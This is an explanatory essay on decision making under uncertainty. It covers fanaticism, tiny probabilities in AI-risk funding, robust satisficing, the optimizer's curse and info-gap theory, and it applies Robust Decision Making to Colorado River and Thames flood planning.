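Long shots don't usually stochastically dominate sure things, because they are less likely to reach modest levels of value. That can change when we also count the value of everything our choice doesn't affect. We have very little idea, for example, how much happiness and suffering past animals experienced. When the possible totals vary so widely, saving one extra life barely changes the chance of reaching any given total, and a small chance of an astronomical gain can change it more. Tarsney proves that with enough uncertainty about this background value, the option with the higher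 expected value stochastically dominates.

For a very large prize, the long shot stochastically dominates the sure gain roughly when its chance of success is greater than the sure gain divided by the spread of the background, measured between its 25th and 75th percentiles. If the sure gain is one life and the spread is a trillion lives, the chance has to be above one in a trillion. Below that, stochastic dominance doesn't rank the two options, and you may take the sure gain. The result assumes that the value of the world is a simple sum and that extreme background totals aren't too improbable. Oddly, it also implies that your uncertainty about the happiness of prehistoric fish could affect whether you may buy malaria nets instead of funding a long shot.

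### The case for taking long odds

Wilkinson argues that fanaticism is counterintuitive but easier to accept than the alternatives. A 99% chance of saving a thousand lives seems better than saving one life for certain, and a 98% chance of saving a million seems better still. If you keep making trades like these, each cutting the chance of success by a hundredth of its current level, it falls to about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 trades. With enough trades, it gets as close to zero as you like.

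To avoid this, you have to reject one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory has at least one of three features. A "reckless" theory recommends giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous. A "timid" theory sometimes recommends passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third kind of theory allows X to be better than Y, and Y better than Z, without X being better than Z. The probability-of-success rule is timid. With a target of 5, it ranks a sure 5 above a 99.9999% chance of 5 million. Beckstead and Thomas add that even timid theories tend to recommend some long shots. The probability-of-success rule does so when nothing else can reach the target.

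Another of Wilkinson's objections, adapted from Derek Parfit, is that if we reject fanaticism, the right choice can depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. If a target applies to all the value in history, then whether a project helps us reach it depends partly on how well the Egyptians lived. This seems absurd, but a similar dependence seems reasonable in the spacecraft example, where civilizations we will never meet affect which spacecraft to build. Anyone convinced by that example has some reason to accept that ancient Egypt can matter too.

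Many people find fanaticism unbelievable. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*) agrees that first impressions can be unreliable, but says that his opposition to fanaticism grows stronger the more he reflects.

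Outside these extremes, the case for accepting a probable loss is much stronger. Carlsmith, in *On expected utility, part 2*, compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Suppose 1,000 people are drowning, and the safe option saves one of them at random. The safe option gives each person a 0.1% chance of being saved and the gamble gives each 1%, so all would want you to gamble. The gamble will probably save nobody, and Carlsmith doesn't think having chosen well is much comfort if that happens.

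Carlsmith also argues for the gamble using coin tosses. If a 50% chance of saving two people is as good as saving one for certain, and the same holds each time the probability halves and the number of people doubles, then after seven tosses a 0.8% chance of saving 128 people is as good as saving one. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is clearly better than that. He admits that if the doubling never stops, this argument leads to fanaticism too, which is one reason he is interested in utility functions with an upper limit.

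The drowning example doesn't fully apply to extinction. A 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of a random 10% of humanity pose the same risk to each person, but only the first could cause extinction. Someone who wants to prevent extinction therefore has a reason, beyond each person's risk of death, to choose the second.

Another defense of expected value is that maximizing it gives better results in the long run. If you faced Carlsmith's choice 1,000 times, always taking the safe option would save 1,000 people, and always gambling would save about 10,000 on average. The chance that gambling would save more is about 99.95%. Someone aiming to save 2,000 people over the whole series would also gamble every time. Wilkinson shows that even a risk-averse person who would take the safe option in a single choice can prefer 10,000 long shots to 10,000 safe options.

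He doesn't think this makes risk aversion pointless in practice. It can still lead to different choices than maximizing expected value when the stakes are unusually high, when someone has few decisions left to make, or when the options have equal expected values. The argument also fails if a loss ends the series. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* gives the example of someone who starts with £1 and can repeatedly bet everything on a coin toss that triples the money or loses it all. Every bet raises expected wealth. After ten bets, the average wealth is about £58, but 1,023 players out of 1,024 have nothing.

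Extinction would end the series of gambles for everyone. Even before then, good and bad luck across different AI safety projects may not average out, because their benefits all depend on humanity's survival. If an option has a one-in-a-trillion chance of working, nobody will repeat it often enough to expect even one success.

### Whether AI risk is a tiny-probability case

Most published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are not tiny. The surveyed safety leaders' median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25%. Tarsney cites a forecasting exercise in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 6% among domain experts and 1% among forecasters with strong track records. Many experts also put the risk from AI specifically at several percent. Few people would ignore a 1% chance of dying in surgery. The catastrophe itself starts to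 look very improbable only to those who put the risk near one in a million.

The difference that one donor can make is much smaller. Tarsney cites a 2017 estimate by Benjamin Todd that spending $100 billion could reduce extinction risk by one percentage point. If every dollar did equally well, that would mean:

| Spending | Reduction in the probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| $3,500 | 1 in 2.9 billion |
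| $1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 100 |

On a more cautious calculation limited to biotechnology risks, Tarsney's figures imply that donating $3,500 reduces the risk by about 1 in 7 trillion. Neither estimate is specific to AI, but they show how much smaller a donor's effect can be than the risk itself.

One person's effect on the probability of an AI catastrophe can be tiny even if the catastrophe is fairly likely. Calling all concern about AI a Pascal's mugging confuses these two probabilities. Similarly, one vote may change a candidate's chance of winning by only one in ten million when the candidate has an even chance, and hardly anyone calls voting a Pascal's mugging. A government policy that cuts a 10% risk by a tenth lowers it by one percentage point, which isn't tiny. A campaigner with a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting that policy adopted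 lowers the risk by one in 100,000 on average.

Small effects are also harder to estimate than large risks. Suppose a $1 million grant would reduce extinction risk by one in 10 million if it works as intended, but has a 40% chance of increasing the risk by the same amount, perhaps by speeding up AI development. Its expected benefit is four fifths smaller than if it were certain to work. If the chance of backfiring is above 50%, the grant increases extinction risk in expectation, and the donor could not detect this by measuring the result.

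## Satisficing when probabilities cannot be trusted

A donor who can't tell whether a grant's chance of backfiring is 40% or 60% can't tell whether it does good or harm in expectation. One response, called satisficing, is to settle for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the one with the highest expected value. But people use the word for three different ideas, and an argument for one may not support the others.

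### Three ideas with one name

Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), imagines someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or reject each before seeing the next, so he takes the first that is high enough. Simon thinks chess players do something similar. Eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but in the two positions he tried, he needed to examine fewer than 100 when he looked for a good move instead of the best one. The standard for "good enough" rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

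Simon argues that people lack the knowledge and computing power to find the best option. Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, tested a satisficing model on hundreds of millions of moves by experienced chess players, and it predicted their choices where models of maximizing failed. This result describes how people choose and doesn't show that they should choose this way. Stopping early can also be a way of maximizing. Simon shows that a seller who knows how likely each offer is can calculate the acceptance price that gives the highest expected sale price.

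The philosopher Michael Slote makes a more radical claim. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, he thinks you may sell your house for a large sum even if you would prefer more and could get it with no extra effort, because the large sum is already enough. This is hard to accept when lives are at stake, because if two safety plans cost the same and one works better in every possible future, choosing the other sacrifices lives for no benefit.

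Robust satisficing is a way to make decisions when the evidence is poor. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, imagine a student choosing between Brown and Swarthmore, mainly for field biology. If Brown has three suitable biologists and Swarthmore has one, Brown can lose a professor and still be a good choice. If Brown is also strong in music and molecular biology, it will suit her even if her interests change. So she should choose Brown if she wants the option that tolerates the most error in her estimates.

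A faster computer would help Simon's chess player but not this student, because no calculation can tell her who will resign or what she will enjoy in three years. Of the three ideas, only Simon's depends on the effort of searching. Robust satisficers compare all their options at once and maximize the range of conditions in which the result is acceptable. They don't have to follow Slote either. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that they could treat robustness as a minimum requirement and then discard any option that another one beats in every respect.

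### From thin evidence to a cautious choice

The argument for robust satisficing starts from the claim that thin evidence is compatible with many probabilities. Schwartz and colleagues compare a ten-year-old and an expert in baseball statistics who both give the Yankees a 25% chance of winning the World Series. The expert's estimate means more, although a player's injury could make it wrong. They argue that for some questions nobody's estimate would mean much, and that people who invent one to complete a calculation may be deceiving themselves.

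Daniel Ellsberg's two urns show how uncertainty about probabilities differs from ordinary risk. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People who want to draw a red ball typically choose the urn with the known mixture. Anyone who would also choose it to draw a black ball can't be assigning a single probability to drawing red from the other urn, because red and black would each need to have less than a 50% chance there.

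The best option under one set of probabilities can be terrible under another. Suppose a funder must choose between two programs. The ambitious one is worth 110 if AI progress is slow but −40 if progress is fast, because the program ties up scarce researchers for years. The steady one is worth 20 either way. Based on the evidence, the chance of slow progress, p, is between 0.2 and 0.8. The ambitious program's expected value is 110p − 40(1 − p), or 150p − 40.

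| Chance of slow progress | Ambitious program | Steady program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −10 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 |

Under robust satisficing, the funder should prefer the program that is acceptable under the most probability assignments. If the funder requires an expected value of at least 5, the steady program is acceptable under every assignment, and the ambitious one only if p is at least 0.3. If the funder requires at least 35, the steady program is never acceptable, and the ambitious one is whenever p is at least 0.5. Robust satisficing can therefore favor a gamble when the standard is high, just as the probability-of-success rule can.

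The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate change, agrees that the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities, but would still use a best guess. In a passage that Mogensen and Thorstad quote, he advises, "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded". With a best guess of 0.6, the funder would choose the ambitious program.

This is less reckless than it sounds, because a best guess should already reflect the suspicion that p might be as low as 0.2. If every value between 0.2 and 0.8 seems equally plausible, the best guess is 0.5, and the ambitious program is worth 35 in expectation, including the cases in which it does harm. So the mere possibility of a bad result doesn't refute Broome. His critics have to show either that the funder has no good grounds for any particular guess, or that the values assigned to the outcomes understate how bad it is to fall below the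 acceptable level.

A more cautious rule looks only at the worst case. In its oldest form, max-min, you assume that each option will have its worst possible outcome and choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Probabilities play no part. The version for sets of probabilities, MaxMinEU, does use them. If R is the set of probability assignments that the evidence allows, an option a gets the score

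min E_P[u(a)], taken over every P in R,

which is the lowest expected utility that any of those assignments gives it. The option with the highest score wins. If utility equals value here, the ambitious program scores −10 and the steady one scores 20.

Mogensen and Thorstad object that MaxMinEU, which ranks options by their lowest expected value across the probability assignments, gives too much weight to the most extreme assignments. Suppose a tax plan has an expected value of 10 on every assignment, while a rival plan has 9 on one extreme assignment and at least 20 on all the others. MaxMinEU ranks the tax plan higher because its lowest expected value is 10 rather than 9. A robust satisficer who needs 20 would choose the rival. A rule that combines each plan's highest and lowest expected values could also choose the rival, but it would ignore every value in between. It would rank two plans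 with the same highest and lowest values as equal, even if one did well on most assignments and the other on hardly any.

### Counting futures without probabilities

Preferring what is acceptable on "most" assignments, or in "most" futures, requires a way to measure how many there are. Mogensen and Thorstad's first challenge is that any such measure seems to be a probability itself.

They trace the problem to a 1972 article, an early source for robustness in operations research, in which Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta scored an initial decision by the share of acceptable long-term plans it leaves open. For example, if there are 20 acceptable plans, and building a small plant now keeps 12 of them possible while building a large one keeps 8, the small plant scores 0.6 and the large one 0.4. Rosenhead and his colleagues recognized that this is equivalent to maximizing expected utility with a utility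 of 1 for acceptable results and 0 for the rest, which is the probability-of-success rule, while treating every possibility as equally likely.

Equal weights are not neutral, because their result depends on how the funder describes the possibilities. If the funder needs 35, the ambitious program is acceptable for values of p from 0.5 to 0.8, which is half the range. But the funder could describe the same program and evidence using the odds of slow progress, p/(1 − p), which run from 0.25 to 4. The program is acceptable for odds from 1 to 4, which is 80% of that range.

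The mathematician Leonard Savage raised the related objection that anyone who puts weights on several probabilities can average them into one ordinary probability. Equal weights on every p between 0.2 and 0.8, for example, give an average of 0.5. A funder who claims to have no single probability but assigns such weights could therefore use the average to maximize expected value.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply. A probability measure covers a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Some philosophers hold that when the evidence is vague, no single probability assignment is correct, and even a perfectly rational person would have only a range of them. If they are right, the weight on part of that range is not the probability that the correct assignment lies there, since there is no single correct one. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure that this will persuade people, because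 researchers often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct assignment to know. The reply also doesn't help someone who counts futures, since exactly one future will happen.

Schwartz and colleagues deny that they need to count at all. They ask how many professors could leave Brown, and how far the student's interests could shift, before she would regret going there. She can compare these margins with Swarthmore's without knowing how likely anyone is to leave. This works well if Brown has the larger margin on every dimension. But if Swarthmore has the larger margin for losing professors and Brown has the larger margin for a change of interests, she has to decide how many resignations are equivalent to a change of interests. It's hard to see how she could do that without asking which is more likely.

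Some choices don't need this comparison. If the funder needs only 5, the steady program is acceptable for every value of p where the ambitious one is, and for others too. It therefore does at least as well however the values of p are weighted. Robust satisficing is easiest to defend in cases like this.

### Good enough in most cases, or best in most cases?

Someone who accepts counting cases could still ask why we should count those in which an option is good enough rather than those in which it is best. Martin Starr's "domain criterion", which helped inspire Robust Decision Making (RDM), counts the cases in which an option is best. The ambitious program is best whenever p is above 0.4, which is two thirds of the range, so Starr's criterion favors it.

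Mogensen and Thorstad answer by treating each probability assignment as a voter. Starr's criterion is then like a plurality election, in which each voter votes for their favorite candidate. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which voters vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

Plurality voting can elect a less popular option when similar candidates split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. The mixture wins. But if two versions with different subsidy levels replace it, and its supporters divide equally between them, the tax wins by 40% to 30% and 30% without gaining any supporters. Under approval voting, most people who approve of one mixture would presumably approve of the other, so the split wouldn't hurt either.

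Vote-splitting is a serious problem for planners because they can divide a policy into as many versions as they like. A funder could list "research grants" as one option or as fifty, and that choice shouldn't determine whether the money goes to research.

Approval voting avoids the problem only if "acceptable" means a fixed level of value. RDM researchers usually define it by regret, which depends on which other plans are being compared. Suppose plan A has low regret in four of seven futures and plan B in the other three, so A is more robust. Then plan C is added, which is far better than A in two of A's four futures and useless in the other five. A and C now have low regret in two futures each and B still has three, so B ranks above A even though neither plan has changed.

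RDM researchers defend regret on the grounds that decision-makers want strategies that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think stable rankings matter more, especially for catastrophes. If the planet became uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, regret would be zero, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

They admit that some other voting method, one without a threshold, might be better still. An obvious candidate is to average each option's expected value over all the voters. Adding a second version of the mixture doesn't change the average for the tax or for the original mixture, so it can't split the vote. With equal weights, the ambitious program averages 35 and the steady one 20. But this method amounts to maximizing expected value with the average as a best guess. Vote-splitting is therefore a reason to prefer robust satisficing to Starr's criterion,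 but not to Broome's advice.

### The optimizer's curse

People who maximize expected value should expect the option they choose to turn out worse than they estimated, even if each of their estimates is unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose two grants are each worth 10, and a funder's estimate of each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. Three times out of four, at least one estimate will be 12. A funder who always chooses the higher estimate therefore expects 11 on average but gets 10.

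The average disappointment grows with the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten.

Real differences between options reduce the average disappointment, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, their article gave an average disappointment of 0.22. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction raised this to 0.54 after a reader spotted an error in the simulation. The original figure of 73% for the chance of choosing the best option was correct. Shared errors also reduce the average disappointment. If the funder's two estimates are always too high together or too low together, it is zero.

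Disappointment doesn't mean the choice was wrong. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the funder had similar expectations of every option beforehand, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. But when some estimates are much noisier than others, a big error can make a mediocre option look best.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the details, the funder forms a prior expectation μ of what such an option is worth. The funder then pulls the estimate V toward it:

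adjusted estimate = αV + (1 − α)μ, where α = 1 / (1 + (σ_error/σ_true)²).

Here σ_error is the standard deviation of the errors, and σ_true is the standard deviation of the options' true values. A noisier estimate has a smaller α and shrinks more.

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal applies this to imaginary charities whose true effects average zero lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. For well-studied charities, the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 50, so α is 0.8 and an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. For speculative charities, that standard deviation is 200, so α is 0.2 and the same estimate shrinks to 50.

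In titotal's simulations of 15 speculative and 15 well-studied charities, a speculative charity had the highest raw estimate 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. Choosing by the adjusted estimates led to a well-studied charity about 90% of the time and saved more lives on average. This result assumes that the true effects of speculative charities vary no more than those of well-studied ones. If they had a standard deviation of 400, α would be 0.8 for speculative charities too, and the correction would no longer favor well-studied charities.

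The curse is therefore a reason to correct estimates before maximizing, since the corrected estimates are still expected values. Ben-Haim objects that nobody can say where the prior and the error distribution should come from. titotal agrees that this is hard, because evaluators see only their estimates, not the true effects. The charity evaluator GiveWell makes no general correction for the curse, but it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13, largely because the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. Funders working on AI catastrophe have even less evidence for choosing a correction, because they can't check their past estimates against whether their work prevented an extinction.

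Satisficing does not avoid this problem, because people also overvalue options that they choose for exceeding a positive threshold (Marks 2013, *The Satisficer's Curse*). Suppose the funder in the example above accepts any grant with an estimate of at least 11. Every grant that passes has an estimate of 12 and a true value of 10, so it falls short by 2, which is twice the average shortfall from picking the grant with the higher estimate.

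### How wrong can the estimate be?

Ben-Haim's own answer to the curse is info-gap decision theory, a formal version of robust satisficing that he developed. It needs an estimate v of what an option is worth, a scale s for how large the errors in that estimate tend to be, and a required value q. If the error could be as large as h × s, the worst possible value is v − hs. The option's robustness is the largest h for which this worst value is still acceptable:

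h = (v − q)/s, or zero if that is negative.

Suppose a new program has an estimated value of 100 and an error scale of 40, while an established one has an estimated value of 70 and an error scale of 10.

| Required value | Robustness of the new program | Robustness of the established program |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 50 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 65 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The established program is more robust unless the funder needs more than 60. A funder who trusted the estimates and maximized expected value would always choose the new program.

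The formula is Roy's ratio with s in place of the standard deviation. Ben-Haim shows that under some conditions the more robust option is also more likely to succeed. This holds, for example, when every option's value follows a bell curve centered on its estimate, with a standard deviation proportional to s. The funder has to know how much noisier one estimate is than another, and that the estimates aren't biased, but not the standard deviations themselves. This is less than the Bayesian correction requires, though still a lot to know when the evidence is poor.

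Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of the method, objects in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010) that it is inherently local. The calculation moves outward from the best estimate until it reaches the first failure, and ignores everything beyond that. Suppose an unknown quantity could be anywhere between −100 and 100, and the best estimate is 0. One plan works only if the quantity is within 3 of zero. Another fails only between 2 and 2.1. Info-gap gives the first plan a robustness of 3 and the second a robustness of 2, although the first works in only 3% of the range and the second in almost all of it. Sniedovich (2012) calls it incautious to rely on such a measure under severe uncertainty, where the best estimate may be a wild guess.

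Sniedovich also argues that info-gap is simply a form of max-min. Schwartz and colleagues see the two as related but distinct. They say max-min insures people against the worst that could happen, which often nobody can specify, while robust satisficing aims at a good enough result in a wide range of circumstances. Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, since the info-gap formula uses the worst value at each distance from the estimate, but the formula doesn't require anyone to specify the worst possible outcome.

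Schwartz and colleagues defend the local search by arguing that people have to make some judgment about what they know and what they don't. If the best estimate reflects real knowledge, it makes sense to care most about what happens close to it. That defense assumes that small errors are more likely than large ones, so it is weakest when uncertainty is most severe. RDM avoids this problem by testing plans against futures spread over the whole range, but ranking the plans by how many futures they succeed in still gives each tested future equal weight.

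### When the worst case should decide

The philosopher John Rawls thought that max-min was usually a poor guide to decisions under uncertainty, but in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he described three conditions that together can make it reasonable: the chooser has good reason to distrust any probability estimates, the chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that max-min would guarantee, and the other options have possible outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner used these conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) to defend precaution about environmental threats. He added that the threats must be realistic, so that far-fetched disasters don't dictate policy.

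Distrusting the probabilities is therefore not enough to justify the steady program. The funder has a case for it if 20 provides nearly everything they want and −40 would be ruinous, but Rawls's argument doesn't apply if they would be much happier with 110 than with 20.

Many people who work on existential risk would not meet the condition of caring little about gains above a guaranteed minimum. Anyone persuaded by Bostrom's estimates of how many people the future could hold will care enormously about those gains. The condition is easier to meet for someone whose main concern is that people alive today can keep living decent lives.

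Max-min also needs an option whose worst outcome is tolerable, and in AI policy there may not be one. If even a long pause leaves some realistic path to extinction, every option has the same worst outcome, so max-min can't rank them, but MaxMinEU still can. If survival counts as 1 and extinction as 0, it ranks a policy with an extinction risk of at most 3% above one whose risk might be as high as 20%. People who use it this way have to agree on how high each policy's risk could plausibly be, but not on a best guess.

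## Robust planning for water supply and climate policy

Water agencies also have to make expensive decisions without agreed probabilities. A reservoir lasts for decades, and nobody knows how much rain will fall in 2050. Some agencies use Robust Decision Making (RDM), which applies robust satisficing with computer models. The agencies set targets, test each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for the conditions in which it misses the targets.

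### The steps of an RDM analysis

RDM grew out of an argument in the early 1980s at RAND, an American research institute that had built detailed computer models of combat. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, skeptics challenged the modelers to predict the war. The modelers declined, saying the models were meant to give insight. RDM's developers later found a way to use models that nobody trusts to predict. They run a model many times under different assumptions to learn which ones would make a plan fail.

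*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this running the analysis backward. In RDM, planners start with a plan, often the one they already have. Without RDM, they usually agree on a forecast first and then look for the best plan for it. If they can't agree on a forecast, they argue about that instead of the plan, and if they agree on a wrong one, the plan may fail.

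First, planners and the people their decision affects list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, and the results they care about. They also choose a model that connects these and usually set a target for each result, such as meeting 95% of water demand every year.

Analysts then create a large set of futures, each of which is one combination of values for the uncertain inputs, such as 10% less rain, 20% more people and cheap desalination. With ten inputs and five possible values for each, there are nearly ten million combinations, so analysts usually choose a few hundred or a few thousand that cover the range well. They test the plan in each one and record whether it meets the target.

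The next step, called scenario discovery, identifies what the failures have in common. A widely used algorithm for this is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It starts with a "box" that contains every future, then repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one end of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of failures among the remaining futures.

Suppose a plan fails in 300 of 1,000 futures. After several cuts, the box contains 250 futures, all with at least 10% less rain and at least 15% more people, and the plan fails in 200 of them. So 80% of the futures in the box are failures, and the box contains two thirds of all failures. More cuts would increase the first figure but reduce the second. Analysts look for a compromise between the two, and they prefer boxes defined by only a few inputs because those boxes are easier to understand.

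Planners can then change the plan to address this weakness, run it through the futures again, and compare how often each version fails and what it costs. They repeat this until they have a few versions worth choosing between. As Mogensen and Thorstad point out, RDM's developers sometimes deny that the method determines the best strategy. They see it as a way to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider.

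Planners can reintroduce probabilities at this stage by working out how likely the futures in the box would have to be to justify the cost of protecting against them. They then only need to agree on whether the probability is above that level.

### Carbon taxes with and without subsidies

In an early study that Mogensen and Thorstad use to illustrate the method, Robalino and Lempert (2000) examined whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for low-carbon technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, including the cost of new technologies, how quickly businesses learn about them from one another, and the damage from climate change. They used 1,611 combinations of these inputs, all of which reproduced the main economic and energy trends from 1950 to 2000 but gave projections of emissions in the middle of this century that differed by up to a factor of ten.

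The tax alone did best if climate damage was low and new technologies spread easily. Otherwise, adding the subsidies was usually better. Adding them where the tax alone was better did little harm, much less than leaving them out where the combination was better. Robalino and Lempert then used a computer to search for plausible futures that contradicted this conclusion and found none.

They also mapped which policy would be better for different probabilities of high climate damage and of obstacles to the spread of technology. The combination was better if both probabilities were moderate or high. This is close to ordinary expected-value reasoning. For any given set of probabilities,

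expected regret = (expected value of always having the best policy) − (expected value of the chosen policy).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest expected regret also has the highest expected value. A map like this therefore shows what someone maximizing expected value would choose at each point. People who disagree about the probabilities can use it to check whether their disagreement affects the choice.

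### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people and to millions of acres of farmland in seven US states and Mexico. In 1922, the states agreed to divide 15 million acre-feet a year equally between an Upper Basin and a Lower Basin. (An acre-foot is the volume of water that covers an acre one foot deep, about 1,233 cubic meters.) In a 1944 treaty, the United States promised Mexico another 1.5 million acre-feet a year. The river's two largest reservoirs are Lake Powell and, downstream, Lake Mead.

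In 2010, the states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that operates the main dams, began a study of whether the river could meet these commitments until 2060. They used RDM to find weaknesses and compare remedies, focusing on two targets. The Upper Basin had to send an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year downstream over every ten-year period, and the surface of Lake Mead had to stay at least 1,000 feet above sea level.

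The analysts combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six forecasts of demand and two sets of operating rules to make 23,508 futures. The flow sequences came from measurements, reconstructions of the distant past and climate models. The Bureau's simulation of the river's dams and users then calculated the results month by month.

Existing management missed both targets in many futures. The Lower Basin was vulnerable if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. The river had already been through such conditions, so this vulnerability did not depend on climate models. In the climate projections, which were all at least 2°F warmer, the Lower Basin was vulnerable even with slightly more rain and snow than in the past. The Upper Basin's main vulnerability was a decline in flow that appeared only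 in the projections.

The states, the Bureau and other participants then put together four packages of remedies, with options such as desalination, reusing wastewater, and saving water on farms and in cities. One package emphasized reliability and another emphasized the environment. The broadest package included every option in both, and the narrowest included only the options they had in common, which most participants could accept.

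The building schedule in every package depended on water conditions. Each year in the simulation, a manager checked the levels of both lakes and the flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set values, the manager added the next option on a list ranked by water per dollar, highest first.

In the futures with declining flow, the broadest package and the reliability-focused one did most to keep Lake Mead from falling critically low. They cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well. RDM didn't determine how much an extra year of safe lake levels was worth, so the participants still had to decide that.

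In a follow-up study, Bloom (2015) compared these flexible plans with carrying on as before, which did badly in dry futures, and with building everything immediately, which was wasteful in wet ones. The flexible plans did reasonably well in both, though they still led to too little construction in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

Bloom also simulated how a planner might learn which future was unfolding. In one example, the river's flow is declining severely, but the planner doesn't know this. In 2012 she assigns a 50% probability to a decline, 25% to a severe decline, and 25% to no decline. By 2040 she knows the flow is declining, but still isn't sure how badly. The decision depends on a probability, although the study started without any. Bloom estimated that once the probability of a severe decline reaches about 30%, the options in the original study are likely to be insufficient,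 and the region should consider more radical ones such as water markets and new pricing.

### The rules for operating the river after 2026

The main rules for operating Lake Powell and Lake Mead expired in 2026, and the federal government used methods for decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) to compare possible replacements. The Bureau of Reclamation describes the comparison in *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft environmental study published in January. The Bureau combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs, and tested each set of rules in the resulting 1,200 futures up to 2060.

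The Bureau of Reclamation defined robustness as the percentage of futures in which a set of rules meets a target. One target was for Lake Powell to stay above 3,500 feet in every month. If the lake falls below 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam can't generate electricity and can release water only through outlets that engineers don't want to rely on for long. With help from other agencies and specialists, the Bureau carried out more than 100 of these robustness analyses for 17 kinds of resource, including fish, air quality and electricity.

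The Bureau then used its own version of PRIM to find the flows at which each set of rules would miss a target. For example, the Supply Driven proposal would probably let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet in a ten-year drought averaging less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The worst ten-year drought on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. So if the future is no wetter than the recent past, this proposal is likely to miss the target, whichever climate model one trusts.

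The robustness percentages are harder to interpret, because the percentage of futures in which a target is met depends heavily on which flows the analysts included. The Bureau of Reclamation chose not to estimate the probability of failure for the same reason. Suppose one set of rules meets the target in all the wet futures and 20% of the dry ones, and another meets it in 80% of the wet futures and 50% of the dry ones. If half of the futures are wet, the second set is more robust, meeting the target in 65% of futures compared with 60% for the first. If two thirds are wet, the first set is more robust, by 73% to 70%. Covering the range of possible flows without large gaps, as the Bureau tried to do, makes analysts less likely to overlook something, but the percentages still depend on how many of the futures are wet.

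The Bureau also put a simplified version of the analysis online so that anyone could design and test operating rules. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 strategies. Some of this work helped shape the proposals in the draft study.

The seven states still hadn't agreed on long-term rules, so the Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026), issued in August, adopts a ten-year framework that sets broad limits and leaves the details to operating guidelines that normally cover two years. It allows cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year to the Lower Basin states, which is 40% of their normal 7.5 million. The Department signed the first guidelines, for 2027 and 2028, the same month.

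Even cuts on this scale may not be enough. The Bureau of Reclamation warns in its final environmental study, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), that in critically dry futures, "large and unprecedented reductions" might fail to stabilize the reservoirs. Ranking the available options by robustness can't solve this problem, because the most robust option may still be inadequate.

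### Plans that change at a trigger

The new Colorado framework allows the rules to change, but leaves many of the changes to later negotiation. An adaptive pathway sets out more of these changes in advance. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its target, and which other measures could then replace it. They choose first steps that keep good options open. They also decide what to monitor and which observation, called a trigger, will make them switch measures.

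The best-known example is the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* plan (2012), which protects London and the surrounding area from tidal flooding. London depends on the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that close against storm surges, and on walls and embankments along the river. The Agency planned for the sea to rise by about 90 centimeters by 2100, but it also considered an extreme case in which the highest water levels rise by 2.7 meters. Building for the extreme case now would probably waste a lot of money, but ignoring it could leave London without time to respond.

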